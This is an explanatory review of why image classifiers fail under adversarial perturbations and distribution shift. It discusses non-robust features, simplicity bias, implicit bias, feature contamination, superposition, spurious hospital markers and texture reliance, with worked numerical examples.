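Here d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C must exceed one divided by the smallest variance, or the attacker could gain without limit.

Apart from constants, the loss along each axis is the squared distance of an input from its class mean, divided by the variance. On ordinary data, this averages 1. The best attack multiplies the distance along an axis with variance s by Cs/(Cs − 1), so the average rises to the square of that factor. The table shows the results for two dimensions and C = 4.

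| Variances | Stretch along each axis | Loss added by each axis | Total added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.33 and 1.33 | 0.778 and 0.778 | 1.56 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.19 and 2.67 | 0.405 and 6.111 | 6.52 |

The total variance is 2 in both rows, but the attack adds four times as much loss in the second, and 94% of that added loss comes from the axis with variance 0.4. According to the theorem, the attack adds the least loss for a fixed total variance when the variances are equal. Ilyas and colleagues describe the weakness as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance: the attacker's change is measured by its ordinary length, while the classifier measures length relative to how much the data vary.

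The formula does not include the class means because it concerns loss, not the number of mistakes. If the means are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the best classifier is right 92.1% of the time with equal variances and 96.1% with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, so the low-variance axis helps on ordinary data. If an attacker can move every input by a distance of 1, accuracy is lower with the unequal variances (62%) than with equal ones (66%).

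A second theorem describes what adversarial training learns in this model. It finds the same means but a larger covariance,

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where λ plays the part of C and falls as the attacker's limit grows. With λ = 4, the variances of 1.6 and 0.4 become 2.07 and 0.82. The ordinary classifier gave the low-variance axis four times the weight of the other one, and the adversarially trained classifier gives it two and a half times the weight. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier treat the low-variance axis as noisier than it is, which costs some ordinary accuracy.

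In this model the weakness comes from the data alone. There is only one best classifier, so the weakness cannot come from training favouring one best classifier over another. More data would not help either, because the classifier is already fitted to the true distribution. The relabelling experiments are good evidence that photographs also contain predictive patterns that are easily reversed, although real networks are not linear and photographs do not follow two normal distributions. The geometry of the data is therefore enough to cause the weakness, though Nakkiran's noisy black and white images show that it is not the only cause.

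### The preference for simple features

A deep network often has more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, tends to reach some of these settings rather than others. Theorists call this tendency its implicit bias. The bias is usually beneficial, and it helps explain why large networks do well on new images.

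One such bias favours simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examined it with data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers scrambled either the simple feature or all the complex ones across examples, so that the scrambled features no longer predicted the label. They then measured the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when they scrambled the complex features, but fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, when they scrambled the simple one.

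So the networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features, although any one of them would have been enough to classify the data. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for modern image networks on pictures that combined handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs.

A network that depends on one simple feature has no other to use when that feature fails. If the feature is a shortcut, like the position of the stars and moons, the network fails once the shortcut disappears. If it is non-robust, an attacker can fool the network by reversing that feature alone. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) credits the 2020 work with tracing both adversarial vulnerability and reliance on spurious correlations to simplicity bias. It adds that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut and with equal amounts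 of data from every group, because one group's examples may be more complex for the network than another's.

Whether a feature is simple depends on the network, not on a human observer. A network can detect faint stripes with a weighted sum of pixel values, which is about the easiest thing for it to compute, but it needs several layers to detect the outline of an ear. This also makes the bias toward simple features hard to test on ordinary photographs, because nobody can list their features or rank them by complexity, so the early demonstrations used partly artificial images. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. In photographs, a single simple feature seldom predicts the label perfectly, so the extreme form of the bias is probably less common there.

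### Training that misses a robust network

Training can end at a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for data that fall into k clusters in a space of d dimensions. Every cluster centre lies at a distance of √d from the origin, the directions to the centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It learns by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

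The proof builds on an earlier result about where gradient flow ends up. Once the loss on n training examples falls below 1/n, the network labels all of them correctly. After that the parameters θ keep growing, but their direction settles toward a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

where N(x) is the network's output. In other words, training heads for small parameters that still give every training example a comfortable score. The problem does not mention how far an input would have to move before its label changed.

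Frei and colleagues show that if there are at least roughly as many training examples as clusters, then with high probability every stationary point of this problem is a network that does well on new data but is vulnerable to small input changes. A robust network for the same data would change its answer only if the input changed by an amount on the order of √d, similar to the distance between clusters, while a much smaller change is enough for the trained network. This smaller change depends only on the distribution of the data, so it works on different test examples and transfers between trained networks.

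A simplified example shows how such a small change can succeed. Suppose there are 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres exactly at right angles. Each centre is 100 from the origin and 141 from every other centre. A classifier can measure how far the input extends toward each centre, as a fraction of that centre's distance from the origin, then give each measurement the sign of the cluster's label and add them all up. At a centre, this score is +1 or −1, matching the label. An attacker can shift the input along all 25 directions at once, by a twenty-fifth of the distance from the origin to each centre, moving away from centres with the same label as the input and toward those with the opposite label. The 25 small contributions add up to 1 and cancel the score, but the total move has a length of only 20.

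A ReLU network can avoid this by having one unit per cluster that stays at zero until the input is halfway to that cluster's centre. Small moves toward many centres then have no effect, and the attacker has to travel 71, half the distance to another cluster. Both classifiers are right at every centre, so the training examples do little to favour the robust one. The additive score is a simplification of the network that gradient flow finds, but has the same kind of weakness.

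The theorem holds for hidden layers of any width. Earlier proofs by other researchers suggested that a network needs a great many parameters to fit its training data without its output changing sharply between nearby inputs. According to Frei and colleagues' result, having that many parameters is not enough, because training may still produce a network whose output changes sharply.

This theorem covers a simpler case than the networks in use. It assumes one hidden layer, clustered data and training that continues indefinitely. It also requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by some number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Many modern networks break this condition because they have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*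 (2025) extends the first half of the argument, the result about implicit bias, to a broad set of non-homogeneous networks, but it doesn't by itself show that these networks end up non-robust.

Training does not always produce a non-robust network. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for mixtures of normal distributions with orthonormal centres, meaning centres of length one at right angles to each other. This setting is close to that of Frei and colleagues, so the outcome must depend on the details of the set-up, which is a reason for caution in extending either theorem to photographs.

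### Learning features that predict nothing

Gradient descent can also make a network depend on features that are unrelated to the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) divide the features of an input into core features, which predict the label wherever the data come from, and background features, which are independent of the label. In their model, the core features are sufficient for perfect classification and the two kinds occupy separate directions in the input, so a network could learn the core features alone. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units still learns both. The network does well on data like its training data but fails when the background features change.

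Training picks up fragile features because of how ReLU units learn. Suppose the core feature equals 0.5 for class +1 and −0.5 for class −1, while the background feature equals 0.5 for both. In a linear model, the first update to each weight is proportional to the average of the label times the feature. This average is 0.5 for the core feature and 0 for the background feature, where the two classes cancel out.

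A ReLU unit that responds only to class +1 outputs zero on class −1, where small changes to its weights have no effect. The class −1 examples, which are half the data, therefore add nothing to the average update and no longer cancel the contribution from class +1. Both weights now receive an update of 0.25.

With these weights, an ordinary example of class +1 gives the unit an input of 0.25. If the background feature changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the input falls to zero and the unit stops responding, although the core feature has not changed. Zhang and colleagues show that the effect persists under weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks parameters during training, and does not occur in linear networks.

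A background feature of this sort was never predictive, so it is neither non-robust nor a shortcut as defined earlier. An engineer who searched the training data for misleading correlations would find none, and the network would still fail in new surroundings.

To test whether spurious correlations explain failures in practice, Zhang and colleagues helped networks learn by using image encoders such as CLIP as teachers. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions and copes unusually well with distribution shift. Each student network had its teacher's architecture but started from random parameters, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's representations of the training images. The experiments covered six teachers and eight datasets.

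The students did about as well as their teachers on in-distribution tests but much worse under distribution shift. On the datasets based on ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap between an ordinary network and the teacher. They closed even less of the gap on two other collections, one of them photographs from wildlife cameras.

Any misleading correlation in the teacher's representation should affect both the teacher and the student, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. Feature contamination could explain it, but there may be a simpler reason. The student was trained to match the teacher's outputs only on the training images, and many functions agree on those images but differ elsewhere. The experiment is better evidence that the training procedure matters than that feature contamination is responsible.

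### Superposition

A layer with 100 dimensions can hold only 100 features in directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more by letting their directions overlap, a practice known as superposition. The cost is interference. Suppose feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, a vector of length one. Reading off feature j then gives

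a_j + Σ a_i · (v_j · v_i), summed over all i other than j

where v_j · v_i measures how much two directions overlap. The sum is an unwanted contribution from the other features. Networks can suppress it with a negative bias, a constant subtracted before the ReLU, so that small amounts of interference come out as zero.

A negative bias can remove interference between features on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs chosen by an attacker. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and 500 features, and one target feature has a bias of −0.5 and overlaps by 0.1 with 400 of the others. A normal input contains four of those others at strength 1, so the interference is 0.4 and the target reads zero. An attacker now takes an input in which none of these features is present and raises all 400 by 0.02. Each adds 0.002 to the target, for a total of 0.8, so the target reads 0.3 although it is absent. This change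 has a length of 0.4. A change of the same length made directly to the target would raise it by only 0.4, which the bias would remove. Spreading the change over hundreds of unrelated features is therefore more effective, and the result might well look like noise to a person.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis used a toy model from 2022 that is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The model stores more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. Across 30 such models, vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with superposition, except for a dip where the model stored features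 in pairs that point in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse by training the toy models adversarially. These models stored fewer features per dimension and had about half as much interference as ordinary ones. Changing either superposition or robustness therefore changed the other, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something besides the number of stored features must matter. Gorton and Lewis suspect it is how the overlaps between features are arranged.

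#### Interference in image classifiers

It is harder to study superposition in real networks because nobody knows their true features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, got around this by looking only at the last layer, where the classes themselves serve as the features and their directions can be read from the weights. For a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix W_e and then scores each class c along a direction w_c, they derive the best small change for turning class j into class k:

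δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

The formula specifies how much the attacker should alter each part of the input, including the parts that belong to classes other than j and k. In small artificial tasks, standard attacks found almost exactly this change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the middle layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This result is less impressive because the label in this task is a simple function of the input, which a wide enough linear network can compute exactly. Any change that altered the network's answer therefore also altered the correct label.

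The same tasks suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, each training run arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations between the input features forced the directions into one arrangement, 98% worked. The data therefore influence which weaknesses networks share, even if the weaknesses come from packing.

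Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. For each successful attack, they compared the interference predicted from the weights with the attack's actual effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

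Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. In a network without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions the network actually used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations, though, concern the form of the attacks, not how vulnerable the networks are. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial robustness in the CIFAR-10 networks stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. If interference between classes were the main source of vulnerability, the networks with wider layers should have been clearly more robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

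#### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training against those attacks should reduce superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) links this reduction to non-robust features. He used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2, treating the weak ones as non-robust. At all four sparsity levels he tried, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training discards the non-robust features, and superposition falls because the model has fewer features left to store.

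Elimadi's data set-up made this outcome almost certain. He allowed attacks of a tenth of the average input length, which comes to roughly 0.9 at the highest sparsity. That is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack could overwrite any weak feature completely. Dropping a weak feature also adds very little error, because the task is to reconstruct the input and the feature is almost zero anyway. In classification, a weak feature can be among the most useful ones, as the low-variance axis was in the two-Gaussian model, and dropping it would add much more error. Elimadi acknowledges that his set-up only approximates the original idea.

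Larger networks give a less tidy picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active entries in a large dictionary. They compute each entry's share p_i of the total activity and then

F = exp( −Σ p_i · ln p_i )

If four entries share the activity equally, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

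Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features in tasks with two classes but cut it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Networks with eight hidden units lost features in every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, early layers lost up to half their features and late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping them when they don't. They also report patterns they cannot explain, such as cases in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

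Gorton and Lewis had also tested ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet. They found that sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. The two findings may be compatible, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes make it a demanding task for a network of that size, and Bereska and colleagues would expect the network to lose features on such a task. But the studies also measured different things. A network's activity could be easier to rebuild for reasons unrelated to superposition, and F measures how evenly activity is spread, not how much the directions overlap. A network could have more features without more interference if it arranges them better.

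Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a good score on such proxies is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's own features, because autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. They conclude that controlled examples connect overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether vulnerability requires it.

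### Whether the explanations compete

The explanations mostly complement each other. The data determine which patterns predict the label and how small a change reverses them. Gradient descent affects which of these patterns a network adopts, and the width of the network's layers affects how much its stored features interfere with each other. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, and superposition, an attack succeeds in much the same way, by adding up many contributions that are each too small to matter alone.

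The two groups disagree about where robustness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that whether a feature is robust depends on the feature, the data and the permitted changes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps with. The fixed-relabelling experiment supports the first view, at least for standard attacks, because an arrangement of features specific to one network would not have helped a new network recognise unaltered photographs.

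Gorton and Lewis reply that adversarial changes consist of interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. That could be right, but the new network would then have to arrange its features in much the same way, and that similarity would have to come from the data. Superposition seems a more natural explanation for adversarial bugs that fool only one network, since these could arise if networks arranged their feature directions differently in each training run. The superposition studies described here did not test this directly.

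The explanations also cover different failures. The two-Gaussian model and superposition explain failures caused by small, deliberate changes to the input. Simplicity bias explains why a network would use the position of a star instead of its shape, which the first two do not. Feature contamination explains how a network can fail in new surroundings without having learned any shortcut. Direct tests on photographs support the role of the data. The evidence for the other explanations comes mainly from proofs about small networks, artificial tasks and correlations in larger networks, so it is still unknown how much they contribute to failures in deployed systems.

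Collecting more data from the same source would probably not remove these weaknesses. The classifier in the two-Gaussian model is derived from the true distribution itself, not from a sample. The theorem of Frei and colleagues still applies when the training set is very large. In Zhang and colleagues' model, training picks up background features through the average update, which more examples of the same kind would not change.

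## How does a difference between training and deployment expose fragile features?

Training gives each feature a weight that reflects how well the feature agrees with the label in the training data, and the weight stays the same once the network is in use. For the simple classifier with weights w_f and a constant b, the average agreement between its score and the label on new data is

E′[ y · score ] = b · E′[y] + Σ w_f · E′[ y · f(x) ]

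where E′ is the average over the new data. Distribution shift can change every average on the right-hand side, but it does not change b or the weights. A feature whose usefulness falls to zero becomes noise with a large weight, and a feature whose usefulness turns negative pushes the score toward the wrong label.

### A body sign and a hospital marker

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans from 10,000 patients, half of whom have a disease. A sign in the body agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases. A marker in the corner of the scan agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases, because the hospital sends most patients with suspected disease to one particular scanner. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign and the marker are independent. At a second hospital, the marker is unrelated to the disease.

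| Body sign | Marker | Patients at the first hospital | Patients at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,075 | 4,250 |
| Right | Wrong | 425 | 4,250 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,425 | 750 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 75 | 750 |

At the first hospital, the marker and the body sign conflict in 1,850 patients, and the marker is right in 1,425 of them. The best possible classifier therefore follows the marker in every conflict and is 95% accurate. At the second hospital, the same rule is 50% accurate, while the body sign alone would still be 85% accurate.

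If both features take the values +1 and −1, training with the standard logistic loss gives the body sign a weight of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and the marker a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. At the second hospital, the marker's contribution averages zero across patients, but for each patient it is still +2.94 or −2.94, which always outweighs the body sign's ±1.73.

The classifier's accuracy at any hospital equals the share of cases there in which the marker matches the diagnosis. The classifier is more accurate than the body sign as long as that share stays above 85%, and a hospital where it is 90% would give no reason for alarm. If the marker indicated the wrong diagnosis in 95% of cases, accuracy would be 5%.

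More body signs would make the classifier safer. If a second, independent sign were as accurate as the first, the two would have a combined weight of 3.47 when they agreed, enough to outweigh the marker. The best classifier using both signs and the marker would score 96.5% at the first hospital and 85% at the second. But a real network might not learn the second sign, given the bias toward simple features described earlier.

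*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) says the most common hypothesis about such failures is that a model relies on a spurious feature when the dependable features predict the label only partly or less well. The hospital example fits this hypothesis. If the body sign were always right, the best classifier would ignore the marker. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* studies that easier case, in which the network can make fewer training mistakes by avoiding the spurious feature, because it points the wrong way in some examples. In the hospital example, the marker points the wrong way for 500 patients, but ignoring it would correct only 425 mistakes and add 1,425 new ones.

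A correlation that breaks does not always cause harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that harmful spurious features can be distinguished from harmless ones by how hard they are to learn. This makes sense, because a network that never learned a spurious feature would not rely on it.

### Which shift breaks which feature

The hospital example involves a change in how the marker relates to the disease. Other changes affect other features, as the table shows.

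| Shift | What changes | Features likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | How inputs with a given label look | Shortcuts tied to the device or file format, and patterns in fine detail |
| New population | How common each label and each group is | Shortcuts that depended on the old mix of cases |
| Changed label rule | Which label the same input should get | Any feature, including robust ones |
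| Corrupted input | Sharpness, noise, contrast or compression | Patterns in fine detail, including many non-robust features |
| Deliberate attack | Each input, in the most harmful permitted direction | Non-robust features, and any shortcut the attacker can alter |

The third row does not involve fragile features as defined here. If doctors lower the blood-pressure reading at which they diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130, a model that measures blood pressure perfectly will still miss everyone in between. A new population can also cause errors without making any feature less reliable. Suppose the marker remains 95% reliable at a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease. Accuracy is still 95%, but among 10,000 patients the classifier flags 95 correctly and 495 incorrectly, because its constant b is still set for a population in which half the patients are ill.

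Some shifts also do much more harm in one direction than in the other. In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) removed the finest detail from every CIFAR-10 photograph by keeping only the lower half of the spatial frequencies along each image axis. People can hardly see the change. Networks trained on the original photographs did badly on the filtered ones, but networks trained on the filtered photographs did equally well on both.

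To find out why, they measured how far an image had to move in various directions before the network changed its answer. After training on the original photographs, small changes to the fine detail were enough. After training on the filtered ones, the network was almost insensitive to such changes. One network trained this way still scored 89.7%, compared with 93.0% for ordinary training, so the fine detail was useful but largely redundant. A few more rounds of training on filtered images also made an ordinary network insensitive to it, which shows that networks rely on such a feature only as long as the training data support it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could not explain why networks use the fine detail when they can do nearly as well without it.

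### Are adversarial examples a kind of distribution shift?

In the 2019 discussion of the relabelling experiments, researchers who study distribution shift argued that adversarial examples are a special case of it. They thought models fail under any shift because they rely on superficial correlations in the data, and that an attack is the worst shift within a set limit. They wanted models to be tested on many more kinds of change, since training against tiny perturbations can make a network worse at handling others, such as fog.

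The definitions support the first part of this argument. Attacking every input produces a new distribution, and a feature's usefulness under attack is its usefulness on the worst distribution the attacker can produce. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such perturbations are only a small part of what models should withstand. But a worst case may be very unlike anything that happens by accident, so a network's failure under attack does not show that it will also fail at another hospital.

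In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the harm done by a small change depends on its direction. An attacker defeats the average of the 10,000 weak features by shifting each one by 0.06 against the label. If each feature instead moves by 0.06 in a random direction, the movements nearly cancel, so the average typically shifts by only 0.0006 and accuracy hardly changes. A systematic change of the same size is ruinous even without an attacker if it lines up with the features the classifier uses. For example, if a new scanner raised every weak feature by 0.06 for all patients, the classifier would give almost everyone the label +1, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

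### Evidence from medical images

Mouton and colleagues compared sensitivity to attack with sensitivity to ordinary image corruption on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST). For each collection, they trained three networks with the same architecture from scratch. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training with a limit of 4/255, and the third learned only from adversarial examples labelled with their random target classes, as in the relabelling experiments.

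They tested the networks on the original test images and on versions with added noise, blur, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other corruptions, and averaged the results over the corruptions. Because some diagnoses are much more common than others, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class. They also ran AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks.

| Images and training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Under attack |
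|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 points on unaltered tissue slides and raised it by 21 points on corrupted ones. On retinal scans, it lowered accuracy by 10 points on unaltered images and raised it by 33 on corrupted ones. The ordinary network was 27.72% accurate on corrupted retinal scans, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. On tissue slides, even the adversarially trained network did worse under corruption than under attack, presumably because blur and noise can change pixels by far more than 4/255.

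The network trained only on relabelled adversarial examples scored 59.24% on unaltered tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. Mouton and colleagues take this as proof that non-robust features alone can support a diagnosis. But because they chose the target labels at random, robust features may also have contributed through the leakage Goh described, and they did not run the version with fixed relabelling that would rule this out. Under corruption, this network's accuracy usually fell about as sharply as the ordinary network's, which Mouton and colleagues attribute to the non-robust features that both use.

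Chest X-rays were the exception. On these images, the adversarially trained network did not perform best under corruption, and the network trained on relabelled adversarial examples still did well, although attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. So a network can fail completely under deliberate changes and still cope with noise and blur. In the terms of the artificial task, the corruptions probably did not align with the features this network used.

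Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions, not images from another hospital. They also did not add similar corruptions to the training images, a remedy that takes less computation and might have closed much of the gap. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so blur removes a larger share of the information than it would in a full-size scan. On unaltered images, repeating the tests with a limit of 8/255 did not change the overall pattern.

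### When adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts

Noise and blur leave the background of a picture where it was. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, asked what adversarial training does when the background itself changes. They began with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the outcome, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average loss under the best attack is

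c₂σ² + ( c₁σ + ε · ‖θ‖_q )²

Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, ε is the attacker's limit, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ is about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖_q is the size of the model's weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares for an ℓ2 limit and as the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ limit.

Suppose a spurious feature is almost an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and its predictions will be nearly the same. The weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so splitting the weight makes the model harder to attack when changes to the input are limited in ℓ2 norm. Adversarial training therefore favours using the spurious feature as well. If that feature is unrelated to the outcome at a new site, half of the model's weight is on noise.

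Under an ℓ∞ limit, both choices have a size of 1, so splitting the weight has no advantage. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third on the spurious feature gives the same predictions with a size of 0.33. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit therefore increases reliance on spurious features when they vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

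Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained networks, ten with an ℓ2 limit and ten with an ℓ∞ limit, with ordinary networks. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy each network lost when objects appeared on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from other pictures of the same class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did. One of the strongly trained ℓ2 networks lost 18.9% of its original accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

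The Waterbirds collection resembles the hospital example. In 95% of its training images, water birds appear over water and land birds over land. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these images and compared its accuracy on the usual and reversed backgrounds. All ten networks trained with an ℓ2 limit had a larger gap than ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ limit. The evidence that training widens the gap is therefore strong for the ℓ2 limit, but the ℓ∞ result is close to chance.

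A shortcut can help a network withstand adversarial attacks. In one experiment, most CIFAR-10 images from five classes were tinted slightly red, and most from the other five slightly green. Networks withstood attacks better as the tint became more predictive of the class, provided the test images were tinted the same way. A good score under attack therefore doesn't show that a network has avoided shortcuts.

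*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* examines when the harm occurs, using artificial data with one dependable and one spurious feature. With ℓ∞ perturbations and a moderately strong spurious correlation, training on perturbed data reduced reliance on the spurious feature in many settings. With a very strong correlation, it helped only if the dependable feature separated the two classes more easily than the spurious one did. In medical tasks the dependable feature often separates the classes less easily, so the less favourable case may be common, although the study tested no real images.

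### Does sensitivity to tiny changes predict ordinary failures?

The medical results and those of Moayeri and colleagues mostly concern different shifts, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mouton and colleagues altered sharpness and noise, and trained with an ℓ∞ limit. Moayeri and colleagues found the clearest harm in networks trained with an ℓ2 limit and tested on changed backgrounds. They also tested their networks on ObjectNet (household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds) and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs). Relative to their accuracy on ordinary photographs, adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary networks on ObjectNet but about equally well on ImageNet-C.

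Adversarial training brought a large gain on corrupted medical images but no relative gain on corrupted photographs. The small size of the medical images may partly explain the difference, but no experiment has tested this.

Robustness to attack and robustness to ordinary shifts can also develop differently during training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed image networks that had been trained on a very large general collection as they adapted to new tasks. On one collection of everyday objects, accuracy under a weak attack rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. Accuracy on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches instead of photographs, rose and levelled off along with ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce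 the two kinds of robustness. However, the two measurements came from different collections, which makes the comparison less direct.

On this evidence, sensitivity to tiny deliberate changes is a reasonable warning sign for trouble with noise, blur and compression, though the chest X-rays show it can be a false alarm. It is of little use for predicting how a network will handle new backgrounds, new hospitals or other shifts that break shortcuts, and a network trained to be less sensitive may handle those shifts worse.

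### Do networks rely on texture?

To predict which shift will harm a network, we need to know which features it relies on, and this is hard to measure even for familiar features like shape and texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters across the whole image.) When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time, whereas ResNet-50's label matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

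They also repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Training on the repainted images raised a network's share of shape choices from 22% to 81% and made it more robust to most distortions, though not to blur. As with the filtered CIFAR-10 images, the shift reduced accuracy more in one direction. A network trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five guesses for 16.4% of repainted images, while one trained on repainted images did so for 82.6% of ordinary photographs.

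Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the mixed images were unfair, because the texture filled the background as well as the object and often included pieces of outline and colour. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling it. People kept 98% and 76% respectively. A more modern training procedure raised the 28% to 62%, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone.

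The 80% and the 28% come from tests that were not equally severe. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their method, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Their comparison across fields is more useful for deployment. Most of their medical networks lost substantial accuracy without colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. A change in the dye used on tissue slides could therefore reduce a medical network's accuracy more than a loss of fine texture would.

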